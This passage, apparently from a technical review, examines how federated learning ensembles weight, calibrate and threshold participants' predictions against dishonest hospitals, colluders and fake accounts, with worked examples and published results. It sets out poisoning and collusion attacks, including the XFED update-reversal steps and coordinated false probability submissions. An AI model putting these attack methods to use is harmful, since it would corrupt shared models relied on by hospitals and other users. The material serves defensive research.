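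Ortiz-Garces, Molina-Granja and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events*, measured how a model's certainty relates to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. They trained seven detectors to recognise attacks, each on data from a different kind of device, including a refrigerator, a GPS tracker and a garage door. All seven voted on events from all the devices. For each of 196,000 votes, the researchers measured certainty as the distance between the detector's score and its boundary between "attack" and "no attack". Of the fifth of votes closest to the boundary, 59% were wrong, compared with 25% of the fifth furthest from it. One detector made more errors when it was more certain.

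A detector's accuracy on its own data was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the shared events. The refrigerator detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on attacks and on normal events, was 0.91 on its own data but 0.69 on the shared events. More refrigerator data would have made the 0.91 estimate more precise but no closer to 0.69. Testing a refrigerator detector on garage door events is an extreme case, and hospitals with the same kind of scanner should differ less.

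Kovalchuk and colleagues avoid using the largest probability as a measure of competence. Instead, their method checks whether a model's logits look like those it produces for familiar data:

1. Each participant sets aside 20% of its labelled data and runs its model on these examples.
2. It fits a statistical model to the resulting logits, with one cluster for each class it has seen.
3. For each public example, the server calculates the log-likelihood of the participant's logits under that model. Unusual logits get a low value.
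4. The server applies softmax across the participants' log-likelihoods to obtain their weights.

These weights can be very uneven. If one of 20 participants has a log-likelihood 5 higher than each of the others, it gets 89% of the total weight. Smoothing the weights by first multiplying the log-likelihoods by 0.25 reduces this to 16%.

The tests used 20 honest participants and varied how many classes each had seen. The table shows the average accuracy of the participants' models on CIFAR-10, in per cent, over three random seeds:

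| Classes seen, out of 10 | Equal weights | Likelihood weights | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 41.9 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| 7 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| 9 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

Judging familiarity helped a lot when participants had seen only a few classes, but the benefit disappeared as their data became more alike. On CIFAR-100, equal weights beat smoothed weights by 0.6 to 1.2 points once each participant had seen at least half the classes. On Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics, smoothed weights gained 7 points when participants had seen two topics and almost nothing when they had seen nine.

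This is a method for non-IID data, not a defence. Without a weight cap, a participant that uploads a false statistical model could receive most of the weight.

### Treating low confidence as a sign of attack

*Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (Li and Abdelmoniem, 2025) assumes that honest participants are more confident than malicious ones, because poisoning disrupts a model and makes it less certain. Its method, CAD, is for participants that share model parameters. Each participant calculates a confidence score on its own training data and sends it with its model. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and splits them into a high and a low group with *k*-means clustering. It discards the models in the low group and weights the rest by confidence score and dataset size.

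CAD's score depends on the loss, not the largest probability, so it measures how well a model fits its participant's labels. An example scores 1 if the model does no better than an even guess over the classes, and close to the maximum of about 2.72 if the loss is very low. A hospital that consistently relabels one disease as another could therefore score highly if its model learns the false labels well.

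In a later version, Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating malicious model fusion in federated learning via confidence-aware defense*, tested CAD with 50 participants. One attack, called "Little is Enough", shifts parameter updates slightly so that they resemble normal variation. Another assigns random labels to the training data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when the attackers know the honest updates:

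| Malicious participants | Little is Enough: federated averaging → CAD | Random labels: federated averaging → CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49.8 → 69.7 | 68.3 → 69.4 |
| 50% | 12.9 → 64.4 | 62.9 → 64.3 |
| 75% | 10.6 → 56.8 | 50.5 → 57.7 |

The success against a malicious majority depends on how the experiment produced the scores. The attackers tampered with their updates but still ran the tampered model on their training data and reported the resulting score truthfully. A real attacker could report a high score instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may alter their scores to resemble those of honest participants, and leave tests against such attackers to future work.

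CAD also discards at least one hospital in every round unless all the scores are equal, because *k*-means always produces two groups. Even if all five hospitals were honest, those with the most difficult patients would probably end up in the low-scoring group.

The assumption that attackers are unsure is false for shared predictions. Both of Roux and colleagues' attacks submit a probability of 1 for the false class, so a server that discarded the least confident submissions would keep every attacker. A server with labelled examples could calculate the loss itself, but this, like fitting a temperature, would still miss selective lying.

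### One threshold for different participants

The combined decisions of the seven detectors also depend heavily on the vote threshold. Ortiz-Garces and colleagues applied two rules to the same unweighted votes. The majority rule raised an alarm if at least four of the seven detectors voted "attack". The other rule used a threshold learned from labelled events, which was two votes. The table compares both rules with the decision of the detector trained on the device in question. The last column uses an error measure based on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance.

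| Rule | Attacks detected | Alarms that were real attacks | Error relative to the device's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device's own detector | 48.3% | 77.5% | 1.00 |
| Four of seven votes | 30.9% | 76.1% | 1.12 |
| Two of seven votes | 94.2% | 75.9% | 0.62 |

The majority rule missed most attacks because the detectors voted "attack" at very different rates. Three did so for at least 60% of events, and the other four for between 2% and 35%. A majority therefore always needed a vote from at least one of those four. Giving more weight to reliable or confident detectors made no clear difference once the server had learned the threshold, and about 500 labelled events were enough to learn it.

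These results have wide margins of error because they come from only seven devices. The 95% intervals for the relative error run from 0.84 to 1.69 for the majority rule and from 0.31 to 1.10 for the learned threshold. Attacks also made up 60% of the test events, far more than in the original data. Adjusting the results to the original rates raised the learned threshold's relative error from 0.62 to 0.82. The low threshold also lets a dishonest detector raise a false alarm whenever just one other detector makes a mistake.

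In another test, the researchers replaced some detectors with versions that voted "attack" for only 1% or 2% of events. This resembles an attacker who blocks alarms by staying silent. Replacing one detector raised the majority rule's average relative error from 1.12 to 1.25, but the learned rule's only from 0.62 to 0.66. However, the server had learned a new threshold for each altered group, so this protection requires new labelled events after the attack has begun.

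A separate experiment with one federated model shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. The model worked well on industrial devices. On patient-monitoring data, it usually gave abnormal records higher scores than normal ones, and its calibration error was only 0.038. But all 10,001 test records scored above the shared threshold, including the 490 normal ones, so the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0. An operator whose cases come from distinct groups should check the threshold on labelled examples from each group, and may need a different threshold for each.

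The benefit of withholding close results also depends on how accurately a reviewer decides them. In a version of the detector test with weighted votes, sending the closest 12.9% of events to a reviewer who was always right raised the Matthews coefficient from 0.542 to 0.644. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, the coefficient reached only 0.563, and sending that reviewer 37.4% of events added almost nothing. An attacker who can push results below the combined minimum can deliberately create extra work for reviewers.

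### Counting votes to protect privacy

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) sets a threshold on the number of models that agree, rather than on their confidence. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an ensemble of "teacher" models trained on separate parts of a sensitive dataset. The teachers vote on public examples, and a student model learns from the answers.

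The threshold mainly protects privacy. PATE is designed to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training record can change the output's probabilities by much. Each record belongs to only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If nearly all the teachers agree, one vote makes no difference. The server adds random noise to the highest vote count and answers only if the noisy count reaches a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. It then adds noise to all the counts and reports the class with the most votes. Papernot and colleagues found that the threshold also improves accuracy, because teachers who agree are more likely to be right.

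A dishonest participant also gets only one vote. *Hot PATE* (2023) describes a version without noise, in which the server answers only if some class has at least *T* votes. With *T* = 4, the five hospitals give the first patient the correct diagnosis, and the dishonest hospital can't block it, as it could under a combined minimum of 0.55. But if one honest hospital's probability falls to 0.49, only three votes remain and the server gives no answer. The second patient gets the wrong answer because the four hospitals that don't recognise the rare disease meet the threshold alone. Under a combined minimum, which takes the specialist's confidence into account, the server would have withheld that answer.

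*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) tested PATE against backdoors, with 200 teachers by default. The vote threshold was crucial to defeating the attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. Five hospitals can't expect the same combination of privacy and robustness. According to *Hot PATE*, the threshold needed for differential privacy grows in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε, where ε limits the privacy loss and δ is the probability that the limit fails. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this ratio is about 11.5, while five hospitals have only five votes.

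Withholding an answer also does less harm in PATE than in a diagnostic service, because the student loses only one training example and there are usually others like it. But a dishonest participant could disagree only on examples of a single rare disease, so that the server withholds most of them and the student never learns to recognise it. An operator who trains a student should therefore count withheld examples separately for each leading class.

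## Combining the three safeguards

The weight cap, the temperature and the confidence threshold all act on the same few numbers, so one of them can undo another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe two ways this happens when a single model has several defences. A later defence can overwrite a change an earlier one made, or remove something the earlier one relies on. For example, an owner may mark a model by training it to respond to a secret pattern. Training the model to resist manipulated inputs can then suppress the response that serves as the mark.

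Checking for the two kinds of conflict predicted whether defences would clash with a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations whose outcome was already known. The common rule of thumb that defences won't clash if they act at different stages, such as before and after training, had a balanced accuracy of 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Both kinds of conflict also occur in a federated ensemble.

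### A working order

1. Check the format. The server accepts one submission from each registered participant, with a non-negative number for each class and a sum of 1. It converts any logits with softmax. This comes first because the next step can disguise an invalid submission: limiting −3 and 4 to the range from 0.05 to 0.95 gives 0.05 and 0.95, which looks perfectly ordinary.
2. Limit extreme probabilities. A temperature can't move a probability of 0 or 1, so the limit has to come before it.
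3. Apply each participant's own temperature, if the server has labelled examples to fit one. This makes confidence comparable between participants before any later step uses it.
4. Decide which submissions count. The server might leave out a participant that did badly on labelled examples, for instance.
5. Compute the weights of the remaining participants and cap them. Removing anyone after this step would raise the others' weights again.
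6. Average the submissions.
7. Decide whether to answer. Only the average shows how much support the top class has.

The server should also keep the original submissions and check those for suspiciously high confidence, because the limit in step 2 removes it.

The temperature in step 3 also has to be fitted to limited submissions. The hospital in the earlier example, always 99% confident but right only 76% of the time, had a fitted temperature of about 4. If the server limits the hospital's confidence to 0.95 and then applies a temperature of 4, the result is 0.68, lower than the hospital's record justifies. Fitting after the limit gives a temperature of about 2.6 and a confidence of 0.76.

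Parts of this order appear in published systems. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) filters parameter updates before averaging the ones it keeps. In *Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher*, participants first drop their own misleading predictions, then the server averages the rest and removes ambiguous results. A dishonest participant can skip the first filter, so where attacks are expected, the server also needs to filter predictions before averaging them.

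### Removing submissions after capping

Suppose the server caps the five hospitals' weights at 0.20 and then discards submissions with confidence below 0.65. As before, three submissions remain. Rescaling their weights to sum to 1 raises the dishonest hospital's weight to 0.333, well above the cap, and the ensemble misses the disease.

Capping after the removal still doesn't produce a correct diagnosis, because three submissions are too few for a cap of 0.20. But the server can now detect the problem and withhold the answer. In an ensemble this small, the operator has to choose between a tight cap and being able to reject submissions.

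With more participants, capping the weights after removing participants is enough to enforce the cap. Suppose the cap is 0.20, a dishonest participant has a weight of 0.20, eight honest ones have 0.10 each, and the server removes three of the honest ones. If the server caps the weights before the removal, the dishonest participant's weight rises to 0.286 when the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If it caps them afterwards, that weight stays at 0.20 and the five remaining honest participants get 0.16 each.

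### Softening before a threshold

A shared temperature of *T* = 2 interferes even more with a submission minimum of 0.65. It lowers the honest hospitals' confidence to between 0.551 and 0.604, so all four fall below the minimum. The dishonest hospital's confidence falls only from 0.99 to 0.909. The server therefore keeps only the dishonest hospital's submission and reports no disease with a confidence of 0.909, which would satisfy almost any combined minimum.

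Temperature scaling should still come before selection, but the threshold has to be set for the softened values. With two classes, a minimum of 0.577 after softening at *T* = 2 keeps exactly the same submissions as a minimum of 0.65 before it. Using the lower minimum removes the new error, but the old one remains because a minimum of 0.65 already favoured the dishonest hospital. This ensemble is therefore better off without a submission minimum.

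### A fixed limit can break another guarantee

In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious conflict in systems that share gradients. They limited the length of each gradient before applying a robust rule, one that resists extreme values better than a plain average. In a test on MNIST with ten honest participants, three dishonest ones and very uneven data, a fixed limit of 2 helped against reversed gradients but failed completely against flipped labels.

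They also proved that a fixed limit always breaks the robust rule's usual guarantee, which bounds the distance between the result and the honest mean by a multiple of the spread among the honest gradients. If all the gradients are identical, the spread is zero, so the result must equal them exactly. But if they are longer than the limit, the server shortens them all and the result is wrong, even when every client is honest.

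Their remedy is to set the limit from the gradients. With 13 participants, three of them dishonest, the server shortens the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth longest. This preserves the guarantee, but with a constant up to three times as large.

A fixed limit on probabilities has the same flaw, but much milder. If all five hospitals submit 0.99, a limit of 0.95 lowers the average to 0.95. Since no probability can exceed 1, that limit cannot shift a unanimous two-class prediction by more than 0.05.

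### Calibrating before or after averaging

Temperatures that improve each participant's calibration can make the ensemble's calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared several orders on CIFAR-100, using honest models. The individual models were right 70.8% of the time and the ensembles 78.4%, whatever the temperature. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

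| Predictions | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Individual models, unchanged | 9.8 |
| Average of those models | 5.9 |
| Individual models, each with a fitted temperature | 2.1 |
| Average of those models | 13.2 |
| Average of the unchanged models, then one fitted temperature | 3.4 |

The jump from 2.1 to 13.2 occurs because the ensemble is underconfident. The largest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the models' largest probabilities. Well-calibrated models that are right about 71% of the time have an average confidence of about 71%, so the ensemble's confidence is about 71% at most, but it is right 78.4% of the time. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) states more generally that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated for their top predictions, the ensemble performs no better than its average member.

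Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging the predictions first and then fitting a single temperature. That suits an ensemble of trusted models, but a server facing dishonest participants may still need a separate temperature for each model to correct the unreliable ones. The server can then fit one more temperature to the average, so that doctors see a realistic confidence.

To test whether one participant could have decided the answer, the server should check the lead in the plain average, before the final temperature sharpens it. Suppose the average is 0.55 and the weight cap is 0.20. The lead is 0.10, so a single hospital could have reversed the result. The sharpening rule of Itahara and colleagues would raise 0.55 to 0.73, a lead of 0.46, and the result would wrongly pass the same test.

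### The five hospitals, step by step

The dishonest hospital now starts with a weight of 0.40, and the honest ones have 0.15 each. All five submissions have a valid format. The server limits probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95, which raises the dishonest 0.01 to 0.05. It has no labelled examples, so it applies no temperatures, and it keeps all five submissions. A cap of 0.20 then makes the weights equal, and the average is

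(0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.62 + 0.05)/5 = 0.524

Finally, the server withholds any result with a confidence below 0.55. The table shows what happens to the same patient with some of the steps left out:

| Limit of 0.05–0.95 | Cap of 0.20 | Combined probability of disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.390 | wrong answer issued |
| Yes | No | 0.406 | wrong answer issued |
| No | Yes | 0.516 | withheld |
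| Yes | Yes | 0.524 | withheld |

The cap accounts for nearly all of the improvement, raising the result from 0.406 to 0.524. The limit adds only 0.008 once the cap is in place. Even with both, the evidence is too evenly balanced for an automatic diagnosis, so the case goes to a doctor.

With labelled examples, a separate temperature for the fifth hospital could raise the average to 0.562, enough for the server to issue the correct diagnosis, but only if the hospital lies about those examples too. If a second dishonest hospital submitted 0.01, the server would issue the wrong diagnosis even with both the cap and the limit in place.

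### FedEnTrust: a published combination

Hasan and Li (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Diabetes Prediction in Heterogeneous Health Care Systems*, present a federated ensemble called FedEnTrust, whose design includes all three safeguards. They tested it on the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which contains 768 records of female patients, each with eight clinical measurements and a diabetes outcome. They divided the data among five simulated participants:

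| Participant | Model | Share of data | Listed weight | Weight from initial accuracy | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | random forest | 50% | 0.50 | 0.222 | 78% → 93% |
| Regional clinic | XGBoost | 30% | 0.30 | 0.185 | 65% → 84% |
| Community clinic | decision tree | 10% | 0.10 | 0.199 | 70% → 83% |
| Urban health kiosk | nearest neighbours | 5% | 0.05 | 0.202 | 71% → 81% |
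| Personal health tracker | support vector machine | 5% | 0.05 | 0.191 | 67% → 80% |

In each of the 15 training rounds, FedEnTrust softens every participant's probabilities at *T* = 2, weights them, caps the weights and averages the weighted probabilities. If the top class's average probability reaches 0.7, that class becomes a pseudo-label, a predicted label that participants add to their own training data. Otherwise, FedEnTrust discards the result.

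Hasan and Li give no value for the cap, describing it only as an upper bound. They also give two incompatible accounts of the weights it should limit. Their formula divides each participant's validation accuracy by the sum of all participants' accuracies. With the initial accuracies, this gives nearly equal weights, as the fifth column shows, so any cap above 0.222 would have no effect. However, the weights they list match the participants' shares of the data. If the large hospital really had a weight of 0.50, a cap would matter much more.

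The temperature of 2 also softens predictions less than it seems to. Hasan and Li define the softening step on logits, which random forests, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models don't naturally produce. The server could apply the power formula to these models' probabilities instead, but this would probably have little effect on the community clinic's decision tree. That tree has no depth limit, and such trees normally grow until each branch ends in a single class. Nearly all their probabilities are then 0 or 1, which no temperature can change. Hasan and Li say that testing showed *T* = 2 gave the best balance, but they report no results for other values.

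Softening before averaging also makes the 0.7 threshold stricter. If all participants agreed on a patient, each would need a confidence of 0.845 before softening for the average to reach 0.7. This should keep out many doubtful pseudo-labels, along with some correct ones.

A dishonest participant with enough weight can still get a false label accepted. Suppose the dishonest hospital in our example has a weight of 0.50, the four honest ones share the rest equally, and FedEnTrust's temperature and threshold apply. If the dishonest hospital submits a disease probability of 0, the softened average is 0.287 for disease and 0.713 for no disease. The false result passes the threshold and enters everyone's training data. Raising the submission to a minimum of 0.05 before softening would lower the confidence in "no disease" to 0.620, and capping each hospital's weight at 0.20 without that minimum would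 lower it to 0.541, both below the threshold.

### What FedEnTrust checks, and what Hasan and Li measured

Hasan and Li consider three threats: model poisoning, collusion between compromised participants, and malicious soft labels (their term for false probability vectors). Their main protection is access control through a private blockchain, a shared record that no single member can quietly rewrite. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, checks each submission as follows:

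1. It confirms that the sender is a registered participant.
2. It confirms that the sender's role allows it to submit predictions.
3. It checks the round number, the time and the reported accuracy for consistency.
4. It stores a hash of the submission, a short code that would change if anyone altered the submission later.

Several validators, such as leading hospitals, must then approve the submission before it enters the average. Hasan and Li don't say how many validators there are or how many must approve.

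These checks stop outsiders and reveal tampering after a submission, but they can't show that a prediction is true. A registered hospital that submits 0.01 for a sick patient still has the right identity, role and round number. Validators who review only a hash can't see that the prediction is false. Requiring several approvals stops one corrupt validator from admitting a submission on its own, but it helps against false predictions only if the validators can see the predictions and compare them with something reliable.

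The blockchain worked as an access control system. Of 212 transactions, it rejected 11: six unauthorised queries, three malicious submissions and two invalid role changes. Hasan and Li don't describe what made the three submissions malicious, and in their illustrated example the blockchain rejects a transaction because the sender wasn't registered. None of this tests what happens when an authorised participant sends false predictions.

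| Protection | Published setting | Test against false predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cap | an upper bound, no number | none |
| Temperature | 2 for every participant | none |
| Combined minimum | 0.7 | none |
| Access control | registration, role and metadata checks | none; rejected unauthorised actions |
| Validator approval | several validators, number not given | none |

Hasan and Li claim that the cap, temperature and threshold limit the influence of malicious submissions, and that the validators and metadata checks keep poisoned predictions out of the average. These claims rest on the design, since they leave simulations of label flipping and probability shifting to future work. They also acknowledge that they did not address collusion or model poisoning.

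The accuracy results come from participants that followed the protocol. Hasan and Li report an overall accuracy of 84.2%, compared with 82.7% for an earlier blockchain-based system. The 84.2% is exactly the mean of the five participants' final accuracies, and the overall precision and recall also match the participants' means, so the overall figures appear to describe the participants' models after training on pseudo-labels, not the combined prediction. The reported margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points also looks too narrow, since one model tested on all 768 records would have a margin of about 2.6 points.

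Hasan and Li also don't report any runs with one safeguard switched off. The improvement over 15 rounds is evidence that sharing predictions helped honest participants, but it doesn't show whether the cap, the temperature or the threshold contributed.

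## Limiting colluding and fake participants

A weight cap limits each participant's weight, but colluding participants can combine theirs. Under a cap of *c*, *m* colluders can hold up to *mc* of the total weight. With 20 participants and a cap of 0.08, seven colluders can hold 56% of the weight, although they make up only 35% of the participants.

### The weight of a coalition

The seven colluders reach 56% of the total weight only if each is at the 8% cap. That isn't difficult if the server sets weights by reported accuracy or dataset size, because each colluder can exaggerate its report. The 13 honest participants then share the other 44%, about 3.4% each, which is less than half a colluder's weight.

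In the calculations for a single dishonest participant, *mc* takes the place of *c*. An answer is safe from the coalition if the honest participants' lead for it exceeds *mc*/(1 − *mc*):

| Colluders out of 20 | Honest lead needed, cap 0.05 (equal weights) | Honest lead needed, cap 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.538 | impossible |

Seven colluders with a weight of 0.08 each can choose every answer, because outvoting them would require a lead greater than 1, which is impossible. To keep the weight of a coalition of *m* colluders below half, the operator needs to cap each participant's weight below 1/(2*m*), which is 0.071 for seven colluders. That is not far above the equal share of 0.05, so an operator who guards against coalitions of this size has little room to give better models more weight.

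The threshold for withholding close results must also account for collusion. A lead larger than *c* shows that no single participant decided the answer, but ruling out a coalition of *m* participants requires a lead larger than *mc*. For two colluders among five equally weighted hospitals, the lead must exceed 0.40. With two classes, the server could then issue only answers with a confidence above 0.70.

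### Two dishonest hospitals out of five

Suppose the hospital that submitted 0.62 for the first patient turns dishonest and coordinates with the fifth. Both now submit 0.05. With equal weights, the combined probability of disease is

(0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05)/5 = 0.41

The server predicts no disease for a sick patient, with a confidence of 0.59. Three of the five hospitals are honest and correct, so a majority vote would have given the right answer.

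The basic safeguards don't help here. The weights are already equal, so a cap of 0.20 changes nothing. The false submissions are exactly at the 0.05 limit for extreme probabilities, and the result passes the minimum of 0.55 for the combined prediction. The correct answer would win only if the mean of the three honest hospitals were above 0.80, and it is 0.65.

The server also can't expose the pair by recalculating the result without each participant in turn. Removing one colluder raises the average only to 0.50, while removing both raises it to 0.65. With five hospitals, the server could test all ten pairs, but 20 participants form 77,520 groups of seven. Even a successful search wouldn't show who is lying, because two honest specialists could produce the same pattern.

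### Fake participants

A single attacker can form a coalition by creating fake accounts, often called Sybils. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who simulates many fake smartphones on one powerful computer. A cap on each account's weight therefore doesn't limit the attacker's total weight.

Suppose the fifth hospital registers a second account under another name, and both accounts submit 0.01. The ensemble now has six participants with equal weights of 0.167. Every account is below the cap of 0.20, but the attacker holds 0.333 of the weight. The first patient's combined probability falls from 0.516 to 0.432, and the diagnosis is wrong. Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this, because an attacker who can create accounts freely can create more.

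The server therefore has to control who can register. In an ensemble of hospitals, it can tie each account to a licensed institution and have a person confirm the application. This is harder with phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) notes that attackers can easily create fake participants with emulators and virtual machines, but that systems that verify their participants may detect the fake ones.

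Admission rules can limit the damage from fake accounts that pass screening. The server could give a new participant no weight until it has answered a set of test examples, and admit only a few new participants at a time. This waiting period also discourages participants from abandoning an account with a bad record and opening a new one, but it doesn't stop an attacker who prepares accounts months in advance.

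The cap should apply to organisations as well as to individual accounts. Suppose ten participants have equal weights of 0.10, and one hospital group owns four of them, giving it a total weight of 0.40. If the operator caps each organisation at 0.20, the server reduces the group's four weights to 0.05 each and shares the excess among the other six participants, which get 0.133 each. The server uses the same capping procedure as before, but applies it to organisations and then divides each organisation's weight among its members.

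Two independently owned hospitals may buy their models from the same company, so one corrupted update could falsify both hospitals' predictions. An operator that knows who supplies each model can also cap the combined weight of participants that share a supplier.

None of this prevents separate, properly registered organisations from colluding. As with FedEnTrust's access control, verifying a participant's identity doesn't make its predictions true. Two hospitals or lenders that want the same false result can agree on it. Mouri and colleagues conclude that collusion is not a realistic threat when the participants are organisations such as hospitals, because an attacker would have to break into several well-protected networks, but they assume that the attacker is an outsider.

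### Why similar submissions prove little

Treating unusually similar submissions as a sign of collusion can penalise honest participants. For the first patient, when only one hospital is dishonest, the four honest hospitals submit between 0.60 and 0.70 and the dishonest one submits 0.01. A rule that lowered the weight of similar submissions would penalise the four honest hospitals but not the dishonest one.

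Honest models agree because they are usually right. If two hospitals each choose between two diagnoses, are right for 90% of patients and make unrelated errors, they agree on 82% of patients. Hospitals with similar patients or the same supplier will agree more often. Federated distillation can increase agreement further, since all participants may be learning from the same combined predictions.

Colluders can also avoid looking alike without weakening their attack. The average depends only on the sum of their submissions, so 0.02 and 0.08 do the same harm as 0.05 and 0.05, and the colluders can change the split for every patient.

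Shared mistakes are better evidence of collusion than shared answers. If the two hospitals' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1% of labelled examples. If both are wrong on 8%, their errors are related, but the cause could be an old scanner model or a common supplier. The operator has reason to investigate and perhaps to cap their combined weight, but not yet to exclude either hospital.

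### An attack without communication

Even perfect detection of coordination would leave some joint attacks undetected. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for attackers that never communicate with one another. Their example is malware that infects many phones and runs the same code on each. The participants share model parameters, and each infected phone does the following in every round:

1. It trains on its own data and calculates an honest update.
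2. It takes the direction exactly opposite to that update.
3. It looks at how much the server's shared model changed in earlier rounds and estimates how far an update can stray before it looks unusual.
4. It moves its honest update that far in the opposite direction and sends the result.

In a test on MNIST, 20% of the participants were malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the shared model lost from a starting accuracy of 93% to 96%. Min-Max is an older attack in which the malicious participants pool their information.

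| Server's method | XFED, no communication | Min-Max, shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 |

XFED did more damage than the coordinated attack against every method except FLTrust. Coordination still helped in some cases. A trimmed mean lost 21.3 points under a coordinated attack that also used knowledge of the server's rule, compared with 15.2 under XFED. With only 5% of participants malicious, XFED broke several defences, including SignGuard and FLAME.

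FoolsGold, which treats similar updates as a sign of fake participants, was unreliable. It performed poorly against a few attackers, better against more, and poorly again when they made up a large share of participants.

FLTrust, which checks updates against trusted data, was the most robust. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that robust systems usually work only if most participants are honest, and that those that don't require this, such as FLTrust, need extra data at the server. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the class distribution of the trusted data further, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. If no trusted data are available, they recommend Multi-Krum, but only when fewer than 20% of participants are malicious.

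Someone gave all the attackers the same goal and code, so they are not fully independent. But the experiment rules out a defence that relies on catching them communicating during the attack.

XFED can't run on predictions, because a participant that shares only probabilities has no update to reverse. But dishonest participants can align their false predictions just as well by following a simple rule. In the faint chest scan example, the honest hospitals gave viral pneumonia 0.50, clear lungs 0.30 and bacterial pneumonia 0.20. Suppose two of the five hospitals are dishonest and have never been in contact, and each puts all its probability on the class its own model ranks second. If their models resemble the honest ones, both choose clear lungs, and the combined result is 0.30 for viral pneumonia and 0.58 for clear lungs.

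### How many liars a vote can tolerate

A defence doesn't need to detect colluding participants if it limits what any small group can do, whether or not its members communicate. Majority voting guarantees such a limit.

The server divides the participants into *N* separate groups. Each group trains one model by ordinary federated learning, and the *N* models vote on every example. When every participant is honest, let *n*₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up.

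A malicious participant belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt at most one model. The worst it can do is move that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With *m* malicious participants in *m* different groups, the winner keeps at least *n*₁ − *m* votes and the runner-up gets at most *n*₂ + *m*. The answer stays the same if

*n*₁ − *m* > *n*₂ + *m*, or *m* < (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

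Cao and colleagues break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so an exact tie also leaves the prediction unchanged if the original winner has the lower number.

Suppose 20 participants form ten pairs, and the pairs vote eight to two. The lead is six votes, so no two malicious participants can change the answer, but three could force a tie.

An operator sees only the votes after any attack, but can apply the same reasoning to them. If the observed lead is six votes, two malicious participants can't have changed the result, because honest votes from them would have reduced the lead by at most four. This guarantee covers every possible attack, including ones not yet invented. However, the answer can still be wrong if the honest participants are wrong.

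In an ensemble that shares only predictions, each participant can be its own group, with no joint training. If all five hospitals recognise a disease, their five-to-zero vote withstands two liars, as in the example of the two colluders. A unanimous vote of twenty participants withstands nine. Pairing the participants would lower this to four, because one liar can then spoil an honest partner's vote as well. Grouping makes sense only when individual participants have too little data to train a useful model.

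If participants train on the combined predictions, the bound covers only one round, because an attack in that round may change honest participants' votes in the next. The bound also counts accounts rather than attackers, so it is only as reliable as the control over registration. In FLCert, the server assigns participants to groups by user IDs that can't change after registration. This prevents a participant from moving between groups but not from registering again.

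Voting also discards confidence, so the second patient's specialist would again be outvoted. The next section covers medians and filters, which are meant to resist coalitions without reducing every submission to a label.

### Certified accuracy in practice

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, introduced the method with random groups that could overlap. If *n* participants form every possible group of size *k*, and *m* of the participants are malicious, the share of groups with no malicious member is

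*s* = C(*n* − *m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the worst case, every other group changes its vote, so the answer is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, exceeds 2(1 − *s*).

Training a model for every possible group is usually impossible. With 100 participants and groups of ten, there would be about 17 trillion models. The server therefore trains models for a random sample of groups and calculates a cautious lower limit for the lead. Sampling introduces a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, which was 0.1% for the whole test set in the experiments.

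Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the ensemble classifies correctly with a margin large enough to tolerate *m* malicious participants. With 1,000 participants and 500 models, each trained by ten participants, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% for 20 malicious participants. Ordinary federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious participant, because that participant can change the shared model arbitrarily.

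The ensemble's certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious participants, which reflects a limit of the proof rather than a measured collapse. Even if all 500 models agree on an image, the lower bound on the winning label's lead is only about 0.937, and 61 malicious participants could in theory overturn a slightly larger lead. A second test used activity records from the phones of 30 people, grouped into all 435 possible pairs. In that test, the proof fails at nine malicious participants, even for a unanimous vote.

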